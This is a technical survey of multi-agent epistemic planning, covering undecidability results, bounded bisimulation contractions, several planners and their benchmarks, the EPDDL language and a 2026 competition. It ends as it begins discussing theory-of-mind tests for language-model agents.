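No algorithm can decide every task in an undecidable class, but many of the tasks may be easy. The number puzzle has preconditions of depth 1 and no factual change, so it belongs to the class that Achilleos proved undecidable. Yet all its actions are public announcements, which can only remove worlds, so a planner can always determine whether a plan exists. For example, with numbers from 0 to 2, if Anne has 2 and Bob has 1, the only announcements they can truthfully make change nothing, so the planner can immediately determine that Bob will never learn Anne's number.

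Bolander and colleagues conclude that epistemic planning is hard when states can grow and preconditions depend on knowledge, both at once. Removing either condition makes the problem decidable. Achilleos likewise suggests that depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty. A designer whose task has preconditions of depth 1 should therefore also check whether its states can grow.

Relying on a task being small is less safe. Bolander and colleagues describe a proof by Sébastien Lê Cong, Sophie Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber that two agents, three actions and six facts are enough for undecidability. The actions and the goal are fixed and only the initial state varies, so no planner can be complete for this domain, even one designed specifically for it.

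Real tasks may fall far below the exponential bounds. In the letter-passing experiments, for example, the states stayed small. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, and planners use heuristics to avoid exploring most of the states. Switching to another framework would not necessarily help. Aucher and Bolander point out that planning with POMDPs, which use probabilities, is undecidable even for a single agent if the number of steps is unlimited.

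How much undecidability matters also depends on which answer the designer needs. Someone who wants Anne and Bob to coordinate needs a plan, and any plan a search finds is valid, even if the search might never have ended without finding one. Someone protecting the door code may instead want proof that Anne has no plan for learning it. The planner must then be able to determine that no plan exists, so the decidable classes matter most for secrecy. Bolander reports that plan existence is NP-complete for some restricted kinds of action, such as public and private announcements of facts. But if Anne can also take actions whose preconditions depend on what others know, a planner may never be able to confirm that the code is safe.

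## Planners that search over possible worlds and limit their depth

Several planners search directly over epistemic states, even though such a search may never end. They repeatedly apply the product update until they reach a state where the goal holds.

The simplest method is breadth-first search. The planner keeps a queue of states, which at first contains only the initial one. It takes the first state from the queue and checks whether the goal holds there. If so, the actions that led to that state are a plan. Otherwise, the planner updates the state with each action that is possible in it and puts the results at the end of the queue. States reached by fewer actions come first in the queue, so the first plan the planner finds is a shortest one.

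Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, give two reasons why such planners are slow. An epistemic state takes much more work to update and check than a list of facts, and the planners have little to guide them towards the goal.

### Merging worlds that nobody can tell apart

Suppose again that Anne steps out for a minute and cannot tell afterwards whether Bob has read the slip. The two worlds become four, because in each Bob may or may not have read it. If she steps out a second time, the four become eight, and after ten absences there are 2,048.

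Most of these worlds are duplicates. In three of the eight, the first code is correct and Bob knows it, because he read the slip during the first absence, the second, or both. Every statement about the code, or about what anyone knows, has the same truth value in all three.

Logicians call two worlds bisimilar if the same facts are true at both and every link from either world has a matching link from the other, for the same agent and to a bisimilar world. In a state with finitely many worlds, two worlds are bisimilar exactly when the same statements of every depth are true at both. Merging all bisimilar worlds gives the bisimulation contraction, the smallest state in which the same statements are true as in the original.

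A planner can find the duplicates by sorting worlds into groups and splitting the groups until nothing changes:

1. Group the worlds by their facts. The eight worlds form two groups of four, one for each code.
2. Split any group in which an agent's links lead to different groups from different worlds. Bob's links lead from one group to the other only at the two worlds where he has never read the slip, so each group splits into three worlds and one.
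3. Repeat until no group splits. Here the next round changes nothing, so four worlds remain.

The second absence has therefore left the state as it was after the first, and so will every later one.

Contraction cannot merge worlds that differ in which statements are true. Each message between the two generals adds a world that differs from all the others on at least one statement, even if only a very deeply nested one. To keep such states small, a planner has to ignore some of what is true in them.

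### Keeping only what matters up to a given depth

A planner with a goal of depth 2 rarely needs to track what is true at depth 17. It can set a depth limit b and replace each state with a smaller one that agrees with it up to depth b.

The standard way to do this is to merge worlds that agree to depth b. Bolander and Burigana (2024), in *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions*, show that the result can be much larger than necessary. A variant of their example has five worlds in a chain. World 1 is the actual world, and Anne has one arrow from each world to the next and a loop at world 5. The statement s is true at the first four worlds and false at the last.

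Let b be 3. Since s is true at every world within three steps of world 1, a single world where s is true, with an arrow to itself, would be enough. But the standard method merges no worlds. "Anne believes that she believes that she believes s" is true at world 1 but false at world 2, because world 5 is three steps away. Shorter statements of the same kind separate the other worlds. Deleting world 5 first doesn't help much, because world 4 then has no arrow leaving it and the remaining four worlds still all differ.

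The standard method is wasteful because it requires every world to be correct to depth 3, when only the actual world has to be. Evaluating a statement of depth 3 uses up one operator in reaching world 2, so at most two are left to evaluate there. Bolander and Burigana therefore give each world a bound equal to b minus its distance from the actual world. One world can replace another if its bound is at least as high and the two agree to the depth of the replaced world's bound.

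| World | s | Distance from world 1 | Bound | Can world 1 replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0 | 3 | It stays |
| 2 | true | 1 | 2 | Yes, they agree to depth 2 |
| 3 | true | 2 | 1 | Yes, they agree to depth 1 |
| 4 | true | 3 | 0 | Yes, they have the same facts |
| 5 | false | 4 | −1 | Not needed, since it is out of reach |

World 1 replaces worlds 2, 3 and 4, and its arrow to world 2 becomes a loop. Bolander and Burigana call the result the rooted contraction and prove that no smaller state agrees with the original to depth b. The rooted contraction can be exponentially smaller than the standard contraction.

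The method has to redirect arrows instead of merging worlds. If it merged worlds 1 and 4, the new world would inherit the arrow from world 4 to world 5. Anne would then no longer believe s, although she does in the original state.

Sometimes two worlds would serve equally well as a replacement. If the choice depended on how the planner had named the worlds, it could represent the same situation in two ways and search both. Bolander and colleagues solve this by giving each world a signature, which lists its facts and, for each agent, the signatures of the worlds that the agent's links reach, down to the required depth. The planner always chooses the replacement whose signature comes first in a fixed order. Two states that agree to depth b then have the same contraction, so the planner can recognise a situation it has already visited by comparing contractions.

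### Raising the bound until a plan appears

How deep must a planner look? The depth of the goal is not always enough, because actions may have preconditions about knowledge. Bolander and colleagues start there anyway and raise the bound only when the search fails. The planner stores a bound with each state and records whether the state is exact or only an approximation. The search then works as follows:

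1. Set b to the depth of the goal and contract the initial state to depth b. If this loses nothing, the state is exact. Otherwise it is approximate.
2. Search breadth-first. In each state, consider only the actions whose preconditions and postconditions are no deeper than the state's bound.
3. If the state is exact, update it, contract the result to depth b and leave the bound at b. The new state is exact if this contraction also loses nothing.
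4. If the state is approximate, subtract the action's depth from the bound, because the updated state is certain to agree with the real one only to that lower depth.
5. If the new bound would be lower than the depth of the goal, give up this branch, because the planner could no longer trust its check of the goal.
6. If the queue is empty and there is no plan, raise b by 1 and search again. Exact states from the previous round do not have to be computed a second time.

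The number puzzle, with 3 for Anne and 4 for Bob, shows why a planner may have to raise the bound. The goal, that Anne knows that Bob knows her number, has depth 2. Reaching it takes two announcements of depth 1: first that Bob doesn't know Anne's number, then that Anne doesn't know his. The first announcement works by removing the world (1,0), where Anne has 1 and Bob has 0, which is three links from the actual world.

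| b | Initial state after contraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Approximate: (1,0) is missing | One announcement would lower the bound to 1, so every branch ends |
| 3 | Approximate: (1,0) is there but has lost its links | The first announcement lowers the bound to 2, but the second would lower it to 1 |
| 4 | Exact: all five worlds and their links | The bound stays at 4 and the planner finds the plan |

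The method is sound. Every plan it returns solves the original task, because the planner accepts a plan only in a state that agrees with the real one at least to the depth of the goal.

It is also complete if the bound is large enough. If some plan of length u works, the greatest depth of any action is c and the depth of the goal is o, then a search with the bound cu + o will find a plan. Even if every state is approximate, u actions use up at most cu levels, which leaves o for checking the goal. In the number puzzle, the formula gives 1 × 2 + 2 = 4, which is the bound that the planner needed. Other tasks need a smaller bound than the formula gives, because factual actions have depth 0 and use up no levels. For a goal of depth 2, a plan with eight factual actions and two announcements of depth 1 needs a bound of at most 4, although the formula gives 12.

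This guarantee applies only if the search at each lower bound ends. Bolander and colleagues describe two versions of the algorithm, only one of which stores the states it has visited. Without this record, the planner could stay at the same bound forever, repeating two factual actions that undo each other, such as opening and closing a door. With it, the search at each bound must end, because only finitely many states differ up to a given depth. The search at bound b takes at most (b + 1)-fold exponential time. If no plan exists at any bound, the planner may keep raising b forever.

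Bolander and colleagues also determine what a designer has to limit to make planning tractable: the number of agents, the number of facts, the depth of the goal, the depth of the actions and the length of the plan. If all five stay below fixed limits, the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the task, such as the number of available actions. Limiting only some of them is not enough. The designer can also fix b, along with the number of agents and facts, but the planner then misses every plan that needs a higher bound. Even with all the limits, the running time contains a constant factor that grows very quickly with depth, so planning can still be slow.

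Because the planner tries low bounds first, it returns a plan that needs little reasoning, but that plan may not be the shortest. It could have Bob fetch a key, open a drawer and read the code when he could have learned it from a single well-chosen announcement. This may be an advantage if people have to follow the plan, since the players in the Canteen Dilemma managed so few levels of reasoning.

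Feng and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, build the limit into the agents instead. Each agent has a theory of how actions work, which includes other agents' theories, but only down to a fixed level. The method checks a plan by working backwards, turning a question about the final state into one about the initial state. This never increases the number of levels, so plan existence is decidable, and the algorithm finds a shortest plan. For someone who wants proof that Anne has no way to learn the code, the method therefore has an advantage over a search that keeps raising its bound. The proof depends on the assumption that nobody reasons beyond the fixed level.

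### The Switches test

In 2024, Bolander and colleagues compared their planner with a breadth-first search that used ordinary bisimulation contraction. They designed one task, Switches, to show the difference. The goal is for an agent to turn on all n switches in a control room, each under the supervision of a different colleague. Only the agent and that colleague see the switch go on, and the others believe nothing has happened. The agents can also tell each other which switches are on.

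| Switches | Depth-bounded planner | Ordinary contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | No plan after 30 minutes |

The goal doesn't involve knowledge, so its depth is 0 and the planner starts with b = 0. At this bound, each state shrinks to a single world that records which switches are on. The planner also ignores all the conversations, because their preconditions concern knowledge. The other planner tracks what every colleague believes about the switches and about the other colleagues, and its states grow with every step.

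The test therefore measures how much time a planner saves by ignoring depth that the goal doesn't need, not how long it takes to plan for a deep goal. If the goal required the first colleague to know that the second knows that all the switches are on, the planner would have to start at depth 2 and consider the conversations too, and it could lose much of its advantage.

Even the faster planner repeated a lot of work. Eight switches have only 2⁸ = 256 on/off combinations, but the version tested did not remember which states it had visited, so it tried the same switches in many different orders. This probably explains why adding a ninth switch made it about eleven times slower.

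The depth-bounded planner was also faster on several standard tasks, including Coin in the Box, in which agents can look into a box to see which side of a coin faces up. In most cases, the two planners examined similar numbers of states, and the time saved in those cases came mainly from smaller states. In the 2025 version of their paper, Bolander and colleagues turned the algorithm into a planner called DAEDALUS and reported that it outperformed EFP 2.0 on several benchmarks.

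### EFP and learned estimates of distance

EFP, the Epistemic Forward Planner, is a family of planners that also search from the initial state towards the goal. They read tasks written in mA*, a language in which each action changes a fact, lets an agent find out whether a fact is true, or announces something to other agents. EFP accepts goals with nested beliefs and common knowledge. Briglia and colleagues count it among the few systems that handle such tasks without restrictions, but say these systems still often need too much computation to be practical.

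Smaller states reduce the computation needed for each step but not the number of steps. With ten actions possible in every state, there are a million sequences of six actions. A heuristic, which is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, lets the planner examine the most promising states first. H-EFP, an earlier planner in the family, calculated its estimates from a planning graph, a standard tool in ordinary planning that works out in layers what could become true after one step, two steps and so on.

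Briglia and colleagues instead train a neural network to make the estimates, in a new version of EFP called *deep*. A drawing of worlds and links is a graph, so they use a graph neural network, which is designed for such data. It starts with a list of numbers for each world. In each round, it updates each list using the lists of neighbouring worlds and the labels on the links to them, so information travels one link per round. The labels matter because a link for Anne means something different from a link for Bob. Some common types of graph network ignore labels, so the researchers chose one that uses them. At the end, the network combines the lists into a single estimate of the distance to the goal.

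To create training data, a planner explores small tasks by following each sequence of actions up to a fixed length. When it reaches a goal state, it gives that state distance 0, then adds 1 for each action as it goes back. For the father with the birthday present, being at home with the present wrapped would have distance 0, and standing outside the post office with the wrapped present would have distance 1. Every state along the way becomes a separate example, so a single run can produce tens of thousands of examples.

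The network also needs some way to tell worlds apart. Briglia and colleagues compared three:

- Numbering worlds in the order in which the planner meets them is cheapest, but the same world can get a different number in the next run.
- A hash function calculates a number from the facts at a world, plus a counter for worlds that share the same facts. This number stays the same between runs, but two worlds that differ in only one fact may get completely unrelated numbers.
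- A string of bits, one for each fact, preserves these similarities. However, it takes up more space, makes every stage slower and requires more training data.

The hash function worked best. When Briglia and colleagues trained the network on states alone, it learned distances to one particular goal and was useless for other goals, so they added the goal to the graph as extra nodes.

In tests on several benchmarks, the learned estimates improved scalability compared with standard baselines. A poor estimate can misdirect the search for a while, but it cannot make the planner accept a wrong plan, because the planner still checks the goal in the actual epistemic state. The first plan that a guided search finds may not be the shortest, and even good estimates do not help show that no plan exists.

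### A common language and a first competition

Comparisons like the one between DAEDALUS and EFP 2.0 have been difficult because planners accept different kinds of action and often have their own input languages. Ordinary planning has a shared language for writing tasks, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) defines a counterpart, EPDDL, that covers everything event models can express.

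A PDDL task consists of a domain with the available actions and a problem with the initial state and goal. EPDDL adds a library of action types, such as public announcements or semi-private sensing. The library describes what each kind of observer notices, so the author of a task only has to choose a type for each action and say what the action does. This reduces the work of writing event models by hand, which Bolander warned about in 2017. Readers can also quickly tell from the library which planners can handle the task.

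Burigana and Fabiano introduce the ideas with a puzzle about four blocks in three columns, which three agents watch through cameras. All three agents know that there are four blocks and can see the top block of each column. The fourth block is under the top block of the left column. The first agent's camera is directly above, so this agent can't tell which column the fourth block is in. The second agent's camera also shows the whole left column, so this agent knows where the block is. It also knows that neither of the others does, which is knowledge of depth 2. The third agent's camera also shows the whole right column, so this agent can rule out only that column. If the block were in the middle column, the second agent couldn't locate it either, so the third agent does not know whether the second knows where it is.

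Lifting the top block would reveal the hidden one to all three agents. A plan that has to keep either of the other two ignorant of it must leave the top block in place, even if the rest of the goal is only about where blocks should stand.

EPDDL was the official language of the first epistemic planning track at the International Planning Competition, held in Dublin in the summer of 2026. The International Epistemic Planning Competition ranked planners first by how many tasks they solved correctly, then by how many they could handle at all, and last by time and memory. Teams submitted their programs before seeing the final tasks, so they could not tune the programs to them. The organisers also supplied free software called plank, which reads EPDDL, checks plans and includes a simple breadth-first planner to build on. A program can check a plan by carrying out its actions one by one, but there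 is no equally simple way to check a planner's result that no plan exists.

DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud, took second place, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, an announcement by UVSQ, the French university where he works. DEPTH stands for "DEL Epistemic Planner with Tier Heuristics", where DEL is dynamic epistemic logic. Like *deep*, it searches over epistemic states and uses heuristics to decide where to look first.

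The competition was also open to planners that do not use event models. Some of these avoid possible worlds and work out what agents believe from what those agents have seen. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2026) extends this approach to facts that change while nobody is looking. Suppose Anne sees a timer at 60 seconds and then at 50, but can no longer see it ten seconds later. In earlier models of this kind, she would believe that it still shows 50. In the new model, she can predict that it shows 40, and Bob, who saw her watching, can form a belief about her prediction.

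## Planners that turn nested beliefs into ordinary facts

A planner that searches over possible worlds has to update a whole epistemic state at every step. The alternative is to fix a maximum nesting depth and have a compiler rewrite the task before planning starts, so that every nested statement up to that depth has its own true-or-false variable. "Bob believes that Anne does not believe s" is then a fact like "the door is open", and a fast ordinary planner can do the search. The hard part is making the variables behave like beliefs. *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2015) presents such a method, and *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) extends it.

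### Which statements get a variable

Muise and colleagues allow only formulas made of a chain of operators followed by a fact or its negation. Each operator is either B_i ("i believes that") or M_i ("i considers it possible that"). A "not" earlier in the chain can always move to the end, because ¬B_a s means the same as M_a ¬s. The goal B_b ¬B_a s therefore becomes the variable B_b M_a ¬s. A belief in two statements joined by "and" becomes two variables, but the language cannot express "or" inside a belief.

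With p facts and n agents, a chain has 2p possible endings, and there are 2n choices for each operator in front. The number of variables at exactly depth d is therefore

2p(2n)^d

For 5 facts and 3 agents, this gives 10 variables at depth 0, 60 at depth 1, 360 at depth 2 and 2,160 at depth 3. Adding the counts up to the maximum depth gives the totals that Muise and colleagues report for a task of this size, which are 70 variables for maximum depth 1 and 2,590 for maximum depth 3.

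Some of these variables are redundant, since B_a B_a s and M_a B_a s mean the same as B_a s. If neighbouring operators must belong to different agents, only 2p · 2n · (2n − 2)^(d−1) variables remain at depth d, or 240 instead of 360 at depth 2. The published totals match the formula without this restriction, so the compiler apparently creates the redundant variables too.

All the variables describe the beliefs of the agent making the plan, who may be an outside observer. If the variables for s and ¬s are both false, the planning agent does not know which code is correct. If Anne makes the plan, B_b M_a ¬s represents her belief about what Bob believes about her, so the formula does not need an extra level for her own outermost belief operator.

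### Extra effects that keep beliefs consistent

An ordinary planner has no way of knowing that B_a s and M_a ¬s contradict each other. The compiler therefore adds effects to every action:

1. An action that adds a statement also deletes its negation.
2. It also adds everything that follows from the statement.
3. An action that deletes a statement also deletes everything that implies it.
4. If the planning agent is unsure whether an effect will occur, the action deletes the negation of that effect. Suppose Bob believes what Anne tells him only if he trusts her, and the planning agent does not know whether he does. Once she has told him s, the planning agent can no longer assume that he still believes ¬s.

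The second rule is manageable because the language has no "or". Without "or", combining two consistent statements never yields a new one, so the compiler can work out the consequences of each statement separately. To do this, it only has to weaken B to M, since an agent with consistent beliefs considers possible whatever it believes. For example, B_b B_a s implies M_b B_a s, B_b M_a s and M_b M_a s.

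Another rule covers what other agents notice. For each action, the task designer specifies the condition under which each agent notices it, such as being in the same room. If Bob believes this condition holds, and believes whatever the effect depends on, he comes to believe the effect has occurred. The compiler applies the rule repeatedly up to the maximum nesting depth, so the designer does not have to write the nested effects by hand.

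The 2021 version adds facts that everyone always knows, such as the layout of a building. Each needs only one variable, because nobody can be wrong or uncertain about it.

### Compiling a deception by hand

Suppose the goal is for Anne to learn the first code while Bob still believes that she does not have it. This goal is written B_a s ∧ B_b ¬B_a s, so the planner has to make the variables B_a s and B_b M_a ¬s true together. Bob knows the code, and at first he correctly believes that Anne does not. He is in the room with her and the slip, and everyone always knows who is in the room. With two agents and a maximum depth of 2, the compiler creates 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 variables for beliefs about the code, and one for the only other fact, Bob's presence.

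To model Anne reading the slip, the author writes a single effect for the first code, which adds B_a s if s is true. The compiler expands this into the effects below, plus a few that do not matter here.

| Condition | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| s | Add B_a s | The author wrote it |
| s | Delete M_a ¬s | It is the negation of B_a s |
| s | Add M_a s and delete B_a ¬s | M_a s follows from B_a s, and B_a ¬s is its negation |
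| B_b s, and Bob is in the room | Add B_b B_a s | Bob notices |
| B_b s, and Bob is in the room | Delete B_b M_a ¬s | It contradicts B_b B_a s |

If Anne reads the slip at once, the last row deletes half of the goal. If Bob leaves before she reads it, the last two rows do not apply, and B_b M_a ¬s keeps its value. An ordinary planner finds this two-step plan without any special handling of belief.

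The plan assumes that Bob suspects nothing. If he knows he has left Anne alone with the slip, he should no longer be sure that she hasn't read it. This inference does not follow from the rules, so the author would have to add an effect to Bob's leaving that deletes B_b M_a ¬s.

The compiler can also produce Bob's version of the task. It keeps the variables that begin with B_b, removes that operator from each, and does the same with the effects Bob would notice. The planner can then check whether Bob would find a plan himself, which matters if he has to carry out part of it.

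### What each level costs

Muise and colleagues tested the compiler on the Corridor task, which Kominis and Geffner (2015) introduced in *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning*. The original version has four rooms in a row, with Anne in room 1, Bob in room 2 and Carol in room 3. Anne can learn a secret in room 2 and has to pass it to Carol without Bob learning it, but people in neighbouring rooms hear whatever she says. The solution is for Anne to learn the secret, walk to room 4 and say it there. The results below are for the 2021 version of the compiler, in which agents can also lie.

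| Agents | Maximum depth | Variables | Time to compile | Time to find a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.8 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 56 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1 | 62 | 0.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 3 | 2,262 | 4.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 30 minutes | Out of memory |

With seven agents and depth 5, the compiler itself ran out of memory. Every plan found had eight actions, so the extra depth did not help in this task. The counts fit the formula exactly if only the secret gets nested variables and another 40 variables describe what everyone always knows.

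In a harder task, Grapevine, each agent has a secret and can share it with everyone in the same room. With eight agents and two goals, increasing the depth from 1 to 2 raised the total time from 6 seconds to more than 9 minutes.

The compiled task is an ordinary planning task, so it can be solved faster as ordinary planners improve. In one set of tasks, robots search rooms for survivors of a disaster, and each robot has to believe that all the others believe where the survivors are. For the largest of these, with four robots, an older planner needed 27 minutes and a newer one needed 18 seconds with the same compiler.

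The 2021 paper also compares the method with EFP 2.0, which searches over epistemic states. On Grapevine with four agents and four goals at depth 1, Muise and colleagues' planner took about half a second and EFP 2.0 took 45 minutes. But greater depth slowed EFP 2.0 only a little, and it did much better with the irrelevant facts removed by hand, solving a task with two goals at depth 2 in 0.9 seconds, while Muise and colleagues' planner took 9 seconds.

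The compilation can also target an answer-set solver instead of a planner. Erdem and Herzig wrote the gossip problem as an answer-set program, a list of rules from which a solver computes a set of statements that satisfies them all. Their statements have the form "agent i knows whether x at step t", where x is a secret or, up to a fixed depth, a fact about who knows whether something is true. Each step has its own copy of every statement, so the program needs a limit on the length of the plan as well as on the depth. But a goal that forbids someone to learn a secret takes only one line, and the solver can minimize the number of steps and then the number of calls. Within ten seconds, it found provably best schedules at depth 1 for up to six people and for eight, but not for seven or for any group larger than eight.

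### Knowing that someone knows one of two things

Suppose now that Bob has not learned the code and stays in the room while Anne reads the slip. He should conclude that she either believes s or believes ¬s. No variable can express this, because it needs an "or" inside a belief. The compiler's rules capture only part of this conclusion. They delete B_b M_a ¬s and record that Bob considers it possible that Anne believes s (M_b B_a s) and possible that she believes ¬s (M_b B_a ¬s).

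Muise and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a secret in an envelope. If Bob looks inside and then watches Anne look, the planner correctly derives that Bob believes she has learned the secret. If Bob watches Anne look first and then looks himself, the planner does not derive this belief, although a person would. It can therefore miss plans that work.

The gap is more dangerous when the goal involves secrecy. In the second case, the variable M_b M_a ¬s, which means that Bob does not believe that Anne believes s, stays true throughout because no rule deletes it when Bob looks. If a planner were asked to let Anne learn the secret without Bob realising, it would therefore accept this plan, even though Bob watched her look.

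### Starting from shared uncertainty

Kominis and Geffner also compile to ordinary planning, but their variables record which situations each agent can tell apart. All agents start with the same list of possible initial states. For each initial state x, a variable L/x means "if x was the initial state, L is true now". For each agent i and each pair of initial states x and y, D_i(x, y) means that i can tell x and y apart.

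In the door example, let x be the state where the first code is correct and y the state where the second is. When Bob reads the slip with Anne watching, D_b(x, y) becomes true and D_a(x, y) stays false. Knowledge then follows from a definition:

K_i L holds at x if L/x is true and, for every initial state z, either L/z or D_i(x, z) is true.

Bob knows s at x because s is true there and he can exclude y. To find out whether Anne knows that Bob knows whether s, the planner applies the definition again with Kw_b s in place of L. Anne does know this, because Bob knows whether s at both x and y. An extra level of nesting therefore needs only another such definition, and the compiler writes definitions only for nested statements that occur in the task.

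This approach becomes slow when there are many initial states. With n agents and m initial states, it needs nm² variables to tell states apart, and m can double with each unknown fact. Solving the muddy children puzzle took 0.02 seconds with three children. With seven, there were 128 initial states and more than 60,000 variables. One planner then took between 55 seconds and 6 minutes, depending on its heuristic, and another found no plan within half an hour.

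Every action in this system is public, although what an agent learns from it can be private. In the Corridor task, Bob does not hear the secret, but he knows that Carol has been told it. A planner that has to hide even this from him, or deceive him, needs a different method, because no agent in this system can have a false belief. The restriction also makes every action separable in the sense used by Bolander and colleagues, so states never grow and the planner can always determine whether a plan exists.

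The plans are also fixed sequences of actions, which must work whatever the agents observe along the way. In *Multiagent Online Planning with Nested Beliefs and Dialogue*, Kominis and Geffner later extended the method to agents who share a goal and choose each action only when it is time to act.

### Changing whole formulas

Huang and colleagues keep "or" by storing the situation as one formula, which can contain any nested belief. They rewrite it into a normal form that uses the operator ∇ to list what an agent considers possible. For example, ∇_a{φ, ψ} means that Anne believes that at least one of φ and ψ is true and considers each possible. "Anne believes that Bob knows whether s is true, but she has no idea which answer he knows" becomes ∇_a{∇_b{s}, ∇_b{¬s}}. Rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer, but the planner can then check goals and preconditions in polynomial time.

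Their planner, MEPK, treats learning about the world differently from changing it. When an agent observes something, the planner revises the formula, keeping the possibilities that fit the observation if there are any. When an action changes the world, the planner updates each possibility separately. In the earlier example, Anne believed the alarm was on exactly if the first code was correct. If she observes that this code is correct, revision lets her conclude that the alarm is on. If someone has instead just reset the lock to this code, the update leaves her unable to tell whether the alarm is on.

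MEPK also returns plans with branches. For example, when two agents must find two boxes, the first agent looks into a room, and the next step depends on what she sees. The planner supports common knowledge only for facts that never change. When one agent tells another something, the person writing the planning problem has to approximate the resulting common knowledge by writing out a few levels of nesting. For this reason, Huang and colleagues did not attempt the muddy children puzzle.

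In Muise and colleagues' comparison, MEPK solved a three-agent version of Corridor at depth 3 in 0.04 seconds, while their method took 0.37 seconds, mostly for compiling. With seven agents at depth 1, MEPK took 14 seconds and the compiled version took 0.2. The results also depend on who writes the task. When Muise and colleagues translated their smallest Grapevine task for MEPK, it grew from fewer than 100 lines to more than 12,000, because they had to write out the effects on agents who notice an action. MEPK then ran out of memory. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because MEPK had to work on a task already expanded for another planner.

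### Working out what agents see when a goal asks for it

A compiler that creates every nested variable in advance creates many that no goal or action will ever need. *What you get is what you see* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2019) describes a planner that avoids this by storing only the facts. Whoever writes a task supplies a function f_i for each agent, which takes a state and returns the part that agent i can see. Anne knows a statement if it is true and she can see everything it mentions. The planner works out nested knowledge only when a precondition or goal mentions it, by applying one function to the result of another. For example, f_b(f_a(state)) is what Anne can see of what Bob sees.

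Each extra level of nesting therefore adds one function call. On Corridor with three agents, total time rose from 0.004 seconds at depth 1 to 0.009 seconds at depth 5. On the same tasks, the time for Muise and colleagues' planner rose from 0.18 seconds to 30 seconds.

Common knowledge also takes little computation to find. The planner takes the part of the state that everyone in the group can see, then keeps only what everyone could still see if that part were the whole state, and so on. Each round either removes something or ends the process, so there cannot be more rounds than variables in the state. In one example, two cameras face each other with an object between them. The object's position is common knowledge because each camera sees both the object and the other camera. If one camera turns around, nothing is common knowledge any more.

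The functions can involve geometry that would be tedious to write out as true-or-false facts. In another task, the first camera has to see an object without the second camera knowing that it does. The planner moves the first camera out of the second one's field of view and then turns it towards the object.

Because the representation is so simple, a state can record that Anne doesn't see a value but not which values she considers possible. The planner therefore cannot handle the muddy children puzzle, in which the children rule out one case after another. It also gives the wrong result when Anne watches Bob read the code on the slip. Anne can't see the code herself, so it is missing from her view of the state, and therefore from her view of what Bob sees. The planner then treats her as not knowing that he has seen it, so a goal that requires her not to know this would count as met even while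 she is watching him.

A later extension adds beliefs, which can be false. An agent believes that whatever it last saw is still the case unless it sees evidence of a change. The planner keeps the sequence of past states to work out these beliefs. Hu and colleagues note that checking a belief still takes only polynomial time.

*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) extends the method to groups. In its example, Anne and Bob can look at a number in a box, but only one at a time, and each sees when the other looks. The number is 2 when Anne looks, then someone secretly subtracts 1 before Bob looks. Anne now believes that the number is 2 and that Bob saw a 2, while Bob believes that it is 1 and that Anne saw a 1. Each is wrong about what the other saw, but both believe that the number is less than 3, believe that the other believes this,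 and so on without end. They have therefore reached the goal of a common belief that the number is less than 3, although they never had common knowledge of it.

In the envelope example, Bob watched Anne look before he knew the number. Once he has seen it himself, he assumes that she saw the same number. The planner can draw this conclusion without storing an "or", because it can go back through the history and fill in the missing value. This works for what people have seen, but not for conclusions they draw from what others say they don't know, as in the muddy children puzzle.

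### Which restrictions matter

| Method | Depth | "Anne knows that Bob knows whether s" when she does not know s | Common knowledge or belief | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muise and colleagues | Fixed in advance | No | Only of facts that everyone always knows | Yes |
| Kominis and Geffner | Any | Yes | Public actions create it, but goals cannot mention it | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Any | Yes | Only of facts that never change | Yes |
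| Hu and colleagues, knowledge only | Any | No | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues, with beliefs | Any | Yes, if she sees him looking | Yes | Yes |

Muise and colleagues reply that most of the interesting tasks they have found need only depth 1 or 2. The examples of coordination and deception with the door code support this, since nearly all of them have depth 2 or less. So do the robots that search for survivors, whose goals are shallow even though their plans are long. Muise and colleagues also argue that planners must restrict what agents can believe to handle large practical tasks, and that users of ordinary planners lose nothing by this, since those planners usually do not support "or" even for plain facts.

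That defence is weaker for "knows whether", which Muise and colleagues call by far the most common kind of "or" in their applications and hope to add. It arises whenever one agent watches another find something out, which is common both in teamwork and in keeping secrets. Cooper and colleagues' *Simple Account* shows that a compiler can include "knows whether" by making it the basic operator, but their system handles only knowledge, not false belief. A designer may therefore need one planner for a task in which Bob is deceived and another for a task in which he watches Anne read a slip.

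## How language-model agents handle what others know

The planners described so far need someone to write down, for every action, who can notice what. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses the actions, can work from instructions in ordinary English and send messages that no designer has modelled in advance. But its choices may not take account of what others know, so researchers have to test whether they do.

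### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Most tests of theory of mind in language models consist of a story and a question. For example, the model reads that Ann moved the marble while Sally was out of the room, and has to say where Sally will look for it. The ability to answer such questions is called literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is the ability to act on the same knowledge, such as by telling Sally about the move before she starts looking. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to a 2025 paper by Matthew Riemer and others.

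An agent can have either ability without the other. One agent may answer correctly that Bob does not know the code and still never tell him. Another may tell Bob everything out of habit, without keeping track of what he knows, and still score well on a test that allows unlimited messages.

Correct answers are also weak evidence of reasoning, because a model may have seen the puzzle before. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work in which trivial rewording of such stories made models fail. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses epistemic puzzles to distinguish reasoning about knowledge from matching familiar patterns.

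### Household tasks with private information

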